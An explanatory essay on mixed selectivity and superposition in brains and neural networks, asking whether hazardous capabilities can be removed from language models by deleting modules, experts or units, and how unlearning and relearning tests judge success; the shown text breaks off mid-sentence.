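# Mixed selectivity and the removal of capabilities from neural networks module by module

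## What selectivity, modules and removal mean

Mixed selectivity is the property of a neuron that responds to several variables. Neuroscientists use the term for cells in the brain, but many units in artificial neural networks behave in the same way. A unit is a single artificial neuron, one of the numbers that a layer of the network computes. Large language models learn from web-scale text, which includes material on pathogens and on breaking into computers. Mixed selectivity bears on whether a developer could find the part of a model that holds, say, hazardous virology, check what else that part does, and delete it.

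In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain why a developer would want to remove a capability from a model. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers set by training), anyone can remove the filters around the model, so a lasting safeguard has to address the knowledge inside it. A developer may also want two versions of a model, a complete one for authorised researchers and a public one without the hazardous knowledge.

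Deletion of this kind needs a module, a part that a developer can remove with a large effect on one function and little effect on others. Mixed selectivity is a reason to doubt that such parts exist. If the units that respond to virology also respond to vaccine design, deleting them also damages a useful capability. If many units each contribute slightly to the model's knowledge of virology, deleting a few may have no effect.

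### Pure and mixed selectivity

Suppose a mouse smells a fruit on another mouse's breath and later comes across a fruit itself. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, use this case to illustrate the terms. The stimulus S is the fruit in front of the mouse (0 for a banana, 1 for a strawberry), and the context C is the earlier smell, coded the same way. Three neurons might then have these levels of activity:

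| Fruit (S) | Smell (C) | Pure: S | Linear mixed: 1 − (S + C)/2 | Nonlinear mixed: 1 − S × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pure neuron responds only to the fruit. Each variable lowers the linear mixed neuron's activity by 0.5 regardless of the other, so a weighted sum describes it completely. In the nonlinear mixed neuron, the effect of one variable depends on the other. A strawberry smell changes nothing when the fruit is a banana, but silences the neuron when the fruit is a strawberry. No weighted sum of S and C reproduces that column. Nonlinear mixing is usually thought to be valuable to the brain because it lets a downstream neuron detect combinations, such as "fruit matches smell", with a simple threshold.

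Researchers classify recorded neurons by regressing each neuron's activity on the chosen variables. If only one coefficient is reliably different from zero, that indicates pure selectivity, while several indicate mixing. The mixing is nonlinear if adding products such as S × C improves predictions on data not used to fit the model.

Whether a unit counts as mixed or pure depends on which variables the researcher picked. Tye and colleagues mention a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is mixed with respect to those two variables but pure with respect to praise in general. The same would hold for a unit in a language model that responds to text about influenza and text about measles. Calling it a virology unit means little until someone lists the alternatives, and a unit can look pure simply because nobody tested a variable that would have shown it to be mixed.

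### Polysemantic units and superposition

Researchers who study the internals of artificial networks more often speak of polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated properties of the input, such as viral proteins and tax law. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats mixed selectivity as the neuroscientists' name for the same thing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish the two, which is useful because mixed selectivity concerns combinations of task variables, and these may be closely related. For example, a unit that responds only when a text both concerns a virus and asks for a laboratory protocol has nonlinear mixed selectivity, even though the two properties are related.

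Superposition belongs to a layer as a whole: the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". In the simplest model, the activity $h$ of a layer is a sum over $d$ features,

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is the direction in the layer's activity that carries it. A layer of $m$ units has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so when $d$ exceeds $m$ some directions must overlap. Overlap alone is not enough for the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt. A single decoding procedure must also recover the value of every feature to within a stated tolerance. In their smallest example two features share one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive value signals the first feature and a negative value the second. The scheme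 fails only when both are present and cancel out, which seldom happens if both are rare.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered superposition as an explanation of polysemantic units, and readers have often conflated the two since. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that a layer with more features than units must have some polysemantic units, but that polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues show this second point with a rotation. If two units each represent one feature, turning the feature directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't overlap, and turning them back recovers the original arrangement exactly.

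The difference matters considerably for deletion. In the rotated layer, switching off either unit damages both features, but erasing one direction that runs across both units removes one feature and leaves the other intact. In a layer in superposition, erasing a direction also removes part of every direction that overlaps with it. A developer therefore has to consider subspaces, which are sets of directions that may each involve every unit, as well as individual units, because polysemantic units do not by themselves prove that two capabilities are inseparable.

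### Layers, experts and routers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Every layer updates that state in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's state separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

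$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l},$$

the previous state plus the attention output plus the feed-forward output. The units that researchers test for selectivity usually sit in the middle of the feed-forward network. It multiplies the state by one matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the nonlinear function is what gives single units a chance of being meaningful. It acts on each unit separately, so the network cannot rotate its directions freely without changing what it computes.

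A mixture-of-experts model replaces the one feed-forward network in a layer with many small ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, describe the standard procedure. A router, itself a small trainable component, gives every expert a score for the token's state $x$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $p_i$ that sum to one. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the largest weights, a set $K$, runs only those, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. The output is

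$$y = \sum_{i \in K} p_i\, E_i(x) + \sum_{j} E^{(s)}_j(x),$$

with $E_i$ for the routed experts and $E^{(s)}_j$ for the shared ones. With four routed experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$, the weights come to 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer returns 0.64 times the output of the first expert plus 0.24 times that of the second. (Many models rescale the surviving weights so that they again sum to one.)

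Real models are much larger. The one that Wang and colleagues trained has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, with eight active for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). Designs also differ in ways that matter for deletion. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that shared experts collect common knowledge so that the routed experts need not duplicate it. Not all models have them. Qwen3-235B has 128 experts and none are shared, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). The developers' report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that in the model's first several layers a fixed function of the token's identity selects the experts, so the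 token "virus" goes to the same experts there in a virology paper as in a computer security manual.

The architecture gives each expert clear boundaries, which makes it tempting to delete, but whether it is also a module has to be tested. Attention, the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers, and any shared experts lie outside the routed experts, so any knowledge those parts carry remains no matter which routed experts a developer deletes.

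### Ways of removing, and ways of checking

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes. There are at least two ways to ablate an expert, and they can give different results. In the example above, setting the first expert's output to zero leaves only the second expert's contribution. If the first expert is instead excluded before the router makes its selection, the third expert replaces it, and the second and third experts process the token with weights of 0.67 and 0.24. The second method is closer to real deletion, and it lets the remaining experts compensate for the missing one.

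A drop in one skill after ablation is weak evidence by itself that the removed part is specialized for that skill, since almost any damage may impair a difficult skill. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms function 1 and spares function 2, while removing part B does the reverse. Pruning is the permanent deletion of units, weights or experts for any purpose, often just to make the model smaller.

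Unlearning changes a trained model's weights, but not its architecture, so that the model loses chosen knowledge. The developer supplies a forget set, data containing the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, data on which performance should be preserved. There is some dispute about what the term "unlearning" should cover. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve it for making a model practically indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without a precisely specified forget set. Work on hazardous capabilities generally has a looser aim. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) treat the two sets as examples of unwanted and wanted capabilities, which need not be part of the training data.

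Under either usage, losing knowledge differs from ceasing to display it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines this difference precisely. Consider a fact nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if the mutual information $I(U(\theta), Y)$ is zero, which means that someone who inspected the new weights by any method would learn nothing about the answer. A model that merely declines to reply does not meet this standard, because its weights still contain the information.

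Nobody can try every method of inspection, so researchers need a practical standard for comparison. Data filtering provides one by removing the unwanted material from the training data before a model is trained from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, which a classifier can then assess. Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot repair an existing model, but it shows what a model looks like when it has not learned the material.

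The comparison matters most in a relearning test, which trains the model further after removal and measures how fast the capability returns. Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline. Any capable model will learn virology if trained on it, so a given number of training steps does not reveal whether the knowledge was hidden or absent. Lee and colleagues address this by running the same training on a filtered model. Deeb and Roger instead retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others that do not follow from them. If the untaught facts return, the weights must still have held them after removal.

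*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual measure of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to weapons recipes or is closely related to them, but not the recipes themselves. In biology, this knowledge lies between general biology, which a model should keep, and instructions for a weapon; the paper calls part of it "expert-level virology". A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high score does not show that it could carry out a plan. Scores a little above chance are hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model may beat 25% without knowing any virology.

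### Three claims about a part

Suppose a developer suspects that one expert stores hazardous virology knowledge. The weakest claim the developer can make is that the expert responds to virology, meaning that the router sends it many tokens from virology papers or that its activity predicts whether a text is about viruses. Observation is enough to establish this. But these observations do not show whether the model uses the expert for virology, or whether the expert responds equally to something the developer did not test, perhaps any text with many technical abbreviations.

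A stronger claim is that the capability selectively depends on the expert. Testing this requires ablating the expert, checking the effect on other skills, and ablating other experts for comparison. An expert can respond strongly to virology and still be dispensable because other experts do the same work. Virology may also depend on an expert only because every other skill does too. Selectivity may be impossible regardless of where the model stores its knowledge, because designing a vaccine and enhancing a virus draw on much of the same biology. Researchers call two capabilities entangled when they depend on the same parts or the same knowledge, so that removing one harms the other.

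A developer ultimately needs to know that deleting the expert removes the capability and that it will not quickly return. Selective dependence does not guarantee this. The expert might only convert questions about viruses into a form that later layers can use, with the knowledge itself stored in those layers. Ablation would then look like a complete success, since the model would fail at virology and still do everything else, but a little further training could build a new route to the knowledge. Only a relearning test can expose such a case, and its result is most informative when compared with that of a model that never saw the material. Lasting removal does not imply selectivity either, since deleting most of a network removes virology along with nearly everything else.

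## Recordings and lesions in brains

Neuroscientists long studied one neuron at a time and discarded those whose responses they could not understand, as Stefano Fusi of Columbia University recalls in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* (2026), a release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. Mixed selectivity became a subject of study once Fusi and others used recordings to show that these responses carry information an animal could use. Other researchers damage or silence groups of neurons, but scientists disagree about what such lesions prove.

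### Mixed responses in the prefrontal cortex

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues analysed recordings from two monkeys performing a memory task. A monkey saw two objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember them and their order. In some blocks of trials, it then saw a second pair and reported whether that pair matched the first (recognition). In other blocks, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order (recall). Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions. Over many sessions, electrodes recorded more than 200 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for following rules.

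A neuron has classical selectivity for the task if its average activity differs between recognition and recall trials. The researchers removed this difference by adding noise to each neuron's activity until the two averages were equal. This preserved any differences tied to particular sequences of objects. Suppose a neuron fires ten times a second when an apple comes first in a recognition trial or a banana comes first in a recall trial, and twice a second when the pairings are reversed. It averages six in both tasks, so the task can't be identified from this neuron alone, but it can be if other neurons indicate which object came first. After the removal, a decoder (a statistical procedure that infers the condition from the activity) could still identify the task, and the same was true of the objects. Its accuracy rose with the number of neurons. Anyone who searches a network only for units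 whose average response differs for one topic would miss this kind of information.

The team also measured dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the population's activity varies across conditions. Each of the 24 conditions corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per neuron. These points can be sorted into two groups in $2^{24}$ ways, or about 16.8 million. A linear readout compares a weighted sum of the neurons' activity with a threshold, which a single downstream neuron could plausibly do. The number of sortings that a linear readout can reproduce grows exponentially with dimensionality, so counting them gives an estimate of dimensionality. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) explain in *Why neurons mix* that the readout has to succeed on trials it was not trained on, because random fluctuations can make points separable by accident in a way that fails on new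 trials.

If every neuron responded only to the first object, only to the second or only to the task, the population could span at most eight dimensions (three for each object, one for the task and one for a constant offset). According to Fusi and colleagues, the recorded activity spanned as many dimensions as the task allowed.

When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality fell. A decoder could still identify both objects on those trials, which suggests that the monkeys had not missed or forgotten either one. The difference was in the nonlinear mixed part of the responses. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice that had to choose which way to turn based on the combination of two visual cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, each neuron carried 86% less information about the combination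 on error trials than on correct ones. Both findings are correlations, so a lapse of attention, for example, could have disturbed the mixed responses and separately caused the mistakes. Fusi and colleagues predict that the areas with the highest dimensionality drive behaviour in tasks with several variables, but they offer this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

### What happens when a mixed neuron is deleted

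An example with three neurons shows why the loss of mixed responses could harm some abilities and spare others. Suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ can each be inactive (0) or active (1), and the animal should respond when exactly one of them is active. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). A linear readout with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ and threshold $t$ responds when $w_a a + w_b b > t$. It must stay silent when both neurons are inactive, so $t$ cannot be negative. It must respond to either neuron alone, so each weight must exceed $t$. But then the sum of the weights exceeds $2t$, and therefore $t$, so any linear readout that meets the first two requirements also responds when both neurons are active.

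Now add a neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity, $c = ab$, which is active only when both of the others are. The readout $a + b - 2c$, with a threshold of 0.5, computes XOR:

| $a$ | $b$ | $c = ab$ | $a + b - 2c$ | After deleting $c$: $a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Without $c$, the readout gives the values in the last column, so it wrongly responds when both neurons are active. It is still right in three cases out of four, and no linear readout of $a$ and $b$ can do better. The values of $a$ and $b$ can still be decoded perfectly, so a researcher who tested only those would conclude that the deletion had done no harm.

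The function AND is true when both neurons are active, and a readout that took it directly from $c$ would also fail as soon as $c$ was deleted. This readout could recover with new weights and a new threshold, because $a + b$ exceeds 1.5 only when both neurons are active. No linear readout can recover XOR without $c$, though a network with a further layer could compute $ab$ again and restore it. The two losses look identical immediately after the deletion and can be distinguished only by further training.

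Redundancy also affects what deletions reveal. Suppose ten neurons all carry $ab$, and the readout subtracts 0.2 times the activity of each. With all ten present, the sum in the last row is 0. Deleting one raises it to 0.2 and deleting two raises it to 0.4, both below the threshold, so the readout still computes XOR. Deleting a third raises the sum to 0.6, and XOR fails. Someone who deleted the neurons one at a time, restoring each before testing the next, would find that no single deletion breaks XOR.

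### The case for mixing and the case for specialised neurons

Fusi and colleagues argue that a brain made of specialised neurons could learn only a few simple tasks. Two variables with ten values each have 100 combinations. Purely selective neurons span at most 19 dimensions, however many there are, while sufficiently varied nonlinear mixing can reach 100. They also argue that because training a monkey on a demanding task engages roughly 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons, the monkey would run out of these neurons after two or three tasks if each neuron served only one. This second argument is good evidence that neurons do more than one job, but it does not favour nonlinear mixing over linear mixing.

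The brain cannot mix every variable with every other. Tye and colleagues point out that 20 yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations, far too many for each to have its own neuron. If the variables instead belong to two tasks with ten variables each, and the animal never needs combinations across tasks, $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ neurons suffice. Mixed selectivity is therefore compatible with modules, since a population could mix variables thoroughly within each task and still consist of two parts that one could remove separately. But Tye and colleagues also describe ways for the brain to reuse the same neurons, with rhythmic activity or chemical signals selecting which variables they mix at a given moment, and then there would be no separate parts to remove.

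Mixing also has a drawback, because a population that represents every combination separately generalizes poorly to new situations. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) suggests that the brain reduces mixing when a task does not need it. One of its experiments examined neurons as monkeys learned a task in which only the context mattered. As learning progressed, a decoder became worse at reading the stimulus set, which was irrelevant, and the combination of stimulus set and context. Decoding of the context itself stayed stable. How mixed a population looks may therefore depend on when in training someone records it.

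Neurons that each respond to several variables can still fall into distinct types. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats that judged the rate of flashes and clicks. They found no groups of neurons with similar response profiles, which should have appeared if the region contained specialized neurons. Selectivity for the different parts of the task appeared to be randomly distributed across neurons.

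*Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion about another region, the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in judging value. Rats made choices that depended on both an uncertain odour and the size of the reward. Neurons in this region formed distinct clusters, and each cluster's profile matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. Neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions, carried a single variable, the overall value of an option. This is stronger evidence for specialisation than clustering alone, because it links what the neurons encode to where they project. But an experimenter who described the same neurons by odour and reward size would call many of them mixed, since confidence and overall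 value both depend on more than one measured quantity.

Evidence from other regions is less clear. Tye and colleagues contrast the amygdala, where about 10–15% of neurons respond to a cue that predicts a shock, with the prefrontal cortex, where 30–40% do. These figures show that the amygdala's response is sparser, but not how many of its neurons respond only to that cue. It is more relevant that some amygdala neurons respond to good outcomes and others to bad ones, and that certain neurons there drive particular functions regardless of context. But Tye and colleagues also cite evidence that the amygdala mixes other variables.

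The prefrontal cortex also contains specialized neurons. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), monkeys decided whether two numbers were the same. Some neurons responded only to number, some only to the decision, and others to combinations. The same population encoded the decision in a subspace that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen, and the decision could still be decoded for new pairs of numbers.

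A population can also contain few neurons that matter for a given purpose. Researchers often estimate how information grows with population size by drawing neurons at random, and the resulting curve rises steadily, as if every neuron contributed. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*, describe evidence that this steady rise is partly an artefact, because in sensory areas a small subset can carry nearly all the information in the recorded population. They add that sparse activity is compatible with high-dimensional mixing. Deleting neurons at random is therefore a poor guide to the effect of deleting well-chosen ones.

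### A survey across the mouse cortex

Part of the disagreement arose because each laboratory used its own animals, regions and tasks. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead compared regions within one dataset. The dataset contains 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded while mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. For each neuron, a regression estimated the influence of eight variables, including the side and contrast of the image, the choice, the reward and the movement of the whiskers. These eight estimates place each neuron at a point in an eight-dimensional space, where neurons of the same type should lie close together.

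Clustering algorithms will divide almost any cloud of points into groups, so Posani and colleagues scored how well separated the groups were and compared the scores with those of simulated neurons drawn from a single smooth cloud with the same average and shape. Among the regions with at least 50 usable neurons, only three had better-separated groups than the simulated data: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and a part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Clustering weakened from the sensory towards the cognitive end of the cortex (a rank correlation of −0.63), while one measure of dimensionality rose (0.75). When they pooled neurons from the whole cortex, clusters reappeared, because neurons in different regions differ. In the release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Lorenzo Posani compares this to a map of voters, which shows clear blocs from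 a distance and mixed opinions up close.

The finding, which *Nature* published in 2026, comes from a test of whether neurons form types. The release interprets it more broadly, as favoring generalist neurons over specialists. But a type can be mixed; for example, one cluster in the visual cortex combined the side of the image, its contrast and the mouse's choice. A region without clusters may also contain some nearly pure neurons, because a random scatter of responses includes a few extreme cases. The survey therefore gives no percentage of pure neurons in the cortex.

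The analysis has two further limits. On average, the regression explained only 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity, so much of what these neurons do lies outside the eight variables. The mice also performed a single task, whereas the dispute is partly about what neurons do across tasks. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Fusi and colleagues acknowledge that neurons might respond differently in a more emotional, real-world situation. But in the same article Liam Paninski, one of the survey's senior researchers, argues that older studies found specialised neurons partly because a single electrode can miss less active neurons nearby that respond to a range of stimuli.

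For removing capabilities, the most useful result is that modularity depended on scale. Most of the tested regions had no natural group of neurons to cut out, but the regions did differ from each other. A large part of a neural network may therefore be a better candidate for a module than a small set of units inside it.

In August 2026, Rediff's news report *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* described a different kind of module. Researchers had found clusters of prefrontal neurons that perform the same computation in varied tasks. Each cluster has a definite function, but removing it would presumably damage every task that uses the computation.

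### What recordings leave open

A decoder can show that information is present in a brain area, but this is weak evidence that a capability resides there. Fusi and colleagues use the retina as an example. It contains all the information an animal needs to recognise an object visually, but in a form that only elaborate circuits can use. A sufficiently powerful decoder could therefore "find" object recognition in the retina. Destroying the retina would abolish visual recognition, along with every other visual skill.

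Silencing a brain region can have a quite specific effect even when its neurons have mixed selectivity. Licata, Kaufman and colleagues (2017), in *Posterior parietal cortex guides visual decisions in rats*, used light to disrupt activity in the region where Raposo and colleagues had found no distinct categories of neurons. The rats became worse mainly at decisions based on what they saw, while decisions based on sound were largely unaffected. The parietal neurons took part in both kinds of decision, but the rats evidently had another route for sounds. Researchers could not have predicted this from recordings of the region alone, because the effect depended on what the rest of the brain could do without it.

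Recordings also cannot show whether other neurons would take over after some are lost, or how much practice this would require.

### Double dissociations and their critics

If a single lesion impairs one skill more than another, the first skill may simply be harder. A double dissociation rules this out. Suppose lesion A leaves an animal at 40% on skill 1 and 85% on skill 2, while lesion B leaves it at 88% on skill 1 and 35% on skill 2. If both skills drew on one common resource, and each declined as the resource shrank, the lesion that left more of it would give scores at least as high on both skills. Neither lesion does, so the two skills must depend on at least two resources, which the lesions must affect differently.

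In *Dissociation in prefrontal cortex of affective and attentional shifts*, Dias, Robbins and Roberts (1996) found that damage to different parts of the marmoset prefrontal cortex, where neurons with mixed selectivity are common, impaired different abilities. The marmosets learned which of two patterns, each made of a shape and a line, earned a reward. Those with lateral prefrontal damage had trouble when the reward switched from depending on the shapes to depending on the lines. Those with orbitofrontal damage managed that switch but had trouble when the rewarded and unrewarded examples swapped roles. Evidently, larger brain areas can make separable contributions even when single neurons within them have mixed selectivity.

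Even when damage to two areas impairs two different skills, neither area has to be a module for the skill that suffered, as David Plaut (1995) showed in *Double dissociation without modularity*. Plaut damaged an artificial network that read words by way of their meanings. One pathway led from the letters to the meaning, and a second, the clean-up pathway, corrected a roughly right meaning into an exact one. Clean-up worked better for concrete words because they had many more features of meaning than abstract words. Damage to the first pathway therefore impaired the reading of abstract words more, since clean-up could still correct errors on concrete words. Severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired concrete words more, because the network had come to depend on clean-up to read them. Both pathways took part in reading every word, so neither was dedicated to one kind.

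The double dissociation reflected a real difference between two parts of the network, but "concrete" and "abstract" were the experimenter's categories. In the network, one part found a word's meaning and the other corrected it. The dissociation was also a matter of degree, since each lesion hurt one kind of word more than the other. Removing a capability by removing a module requires a stricter separation, in which the second skill is nearly unharmed, and a double dissociation alone does not guarantee that.

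Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place produced a range of outcomes, depending on which connections they happened to remove. Someone could pick two extreme cases from that range and present them as a double dissociation, even though both came from the same kind of damage. Neuropsychologists who study single, striking patients run this risk, and so does anyone who ablates hundreds of parts and reports the cleanest pair. Repeating the damage and testing the chosen parts on fresh data reduce the risk considerably.

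Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling some transistors stopped all three games and disabling others stopped none, but some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors perform elementary operations, such as steps in adding numbers, that only one game needed while starting up. It would therefore be wrong to call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors", as the usual reasoning would suggest. Recordings were also misleading, because the activity of many transistors varied with the brightness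 of the last pixel on the screen, although the transistors have no particular role in representing brightness.

A microprocessor is an imperfect model of a brain. It has little redundancy and cannot relearn after damage, so losing a single part is unusually catastrophic. The objection to naming a part after the skill that fails without it depends instead on the small number of behaviours tested. When only three games are tested, a transistor that performs one step of arithmetic can seem specific to one of them. Testing a few hundred programs would probably reveal the mistake.

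The wrong name matters less to someone who wants to remove a capability than to a scientist who wants an explanation, because disabling a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" does stop *Donkey Kong* from starting and leaves the other two games playable. But the experiment does not show that every other program would still run, or that a programmer could not rewrite *Donkey Kong* to avoid the missing operation.

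## When small trained networks specialise their units and when they mix them

Neuroscientists never know every variable that a neuron encodes, and they cannot raise the same animal twice under different conditions. With small artificial networks, however, researchers can choose the variables, repeat the training as often as they like and delete any part, so they can test why units mix variables. Units mix variables when the task needs combinations of them, as in the XOR example. They also do so when the task does not need it, either by chance, because the layer has too few dimensions, or because mixing saves energy.

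### Too few dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the network computes

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b),$$

where $f$ holds the $d$ feature values, $W$ maps them to $m$ hidden units, with $m$ smaller than $d$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat f$ and $f$. Depending on how often the features occurred and how much each one counted towards the error, the trained networks gave a feature a dimension of its own, packed it in with others or dropped it.

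Two features and one hidden unit are enough to show the trade-off. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. If the unit stores only the first feature, the network always misses the second, for an average error of $p$. If the unit stores $f_1 - f_2$, the shared code described earlier, the network misses both features whenever both are present, for an average error of $2p^2$. At $p = 0.1$, the average error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with one feature dropped. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half.

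*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analysed a related model with a simpler error function. Shi and colleagues report that features can share dimensions in this model's best solution only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance, and it is high for variables that are usually near zero and occasionally large. A feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ with total probability $p$, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of $1/p$, so sharing can be optimal when the feature is present less than a third of the time, and most properties of text are much rarer than that.

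Networks can also compute with shared units. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. The obvious solution uses two units per feature, one for each sign, but when features were rare the network used the same units for several features. In one arrangement, a feature wrongly excited an unrelated output and a second unit cancelled the error. Deleting the second unit would therefore damage an output that has no obvious connection with the feature.

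### Chance at the start of training

Units can mix features even when there are enough dimensions for all of them, so a shortage of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many units as features. The weights are random before training, so each feature has its largest weight on a random unit. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages large activity, then tends to concentrate each feature on the unit where it started out strongest, and noise in the units can have a similar effect. If two features start out strongest on the same unit, training can strengthen the overlap.

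Such collisions are common because, as with shared birthdays, there are many possible pairs. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 units each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same unit, so about five pairs collide even though there are ten units for every feature. Avoiding collisions takes roughly as many units as the square of the number of features. Some collisions disappear during training, but according to the review *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that a constant fraction remain.

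How far this carries over to language models is uncertain. In the basic set-up no input contains two features at once, so a shared unit causes few errors. Training data in which the features often occurred together would probably push them into separate units. The effect of regularisation also varies between set-ups. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that penalising activity too weakly left units more mixed. Starting every unit there with a negative bias, so that only strong input activates it, made units about as specialised as the best penalty did, with a lower error. In both studies the starting point matters, so two networks that perform equally well can differ in how mixed their units are.

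Having many units can even encourage mixing. In *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and colleagues (2023) trained a model circuit to sort 20 stimuli into two categories. A layer with many more neurons than there are stimuli can learn this task through a small change to each weight. Learning moved the layer's activity along one common direction, and most neurons became somewhat selective for the category. When the categories depended on context, neurons also became selective for the context. Deleting a handful of neurons could not remove what this circuit had learned, even though the learned change in activity lay largely along a single direction.

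### The joint range of the variables

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues derived an exact condition for specialisation in one family of networks. Activity in these networks, like a neuron's firing rate, cannot be negative. The networks must encode a set of variables perfectly while using as little energy as possible, where energy is the average squared activity plus a penalty on the squared weights.

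Compare a mixed unit with two specialised units that carry the same variables:

$$z = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + b, \qquad z' = w_1 s_1 + b', \qquad z'' = w_2 s_2 + b''.$$

If $s_1$ and $s_2$ average zero and are uncorrelated, the terms that involve them contribute the same energy to both designs, so any difference in energy comes from the biases. Each bias must be just large enough to keep its unit's activity from going negative. Mixing saves energy if $b^2 < b'^2 + b''^2$.

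Let both variables run from −1 to 1 and both weights be 1. Each specialised unit needs a bias of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If both variables equal −1 in some case in the data, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, which carries a penalty of 4, so specialised units are better. If the two variables are never low together, so that their sum never falls below −1, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1. Its penalty is then 1, so mixing is better. The two designs have equal penalties when the lowest sum is about −1.41.

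The full theorem also allows for correlation. For two variables centred on zero, with signs chosen so that each one's minimum is no further from zero than its maximum, the best network has only specialised units if and only if

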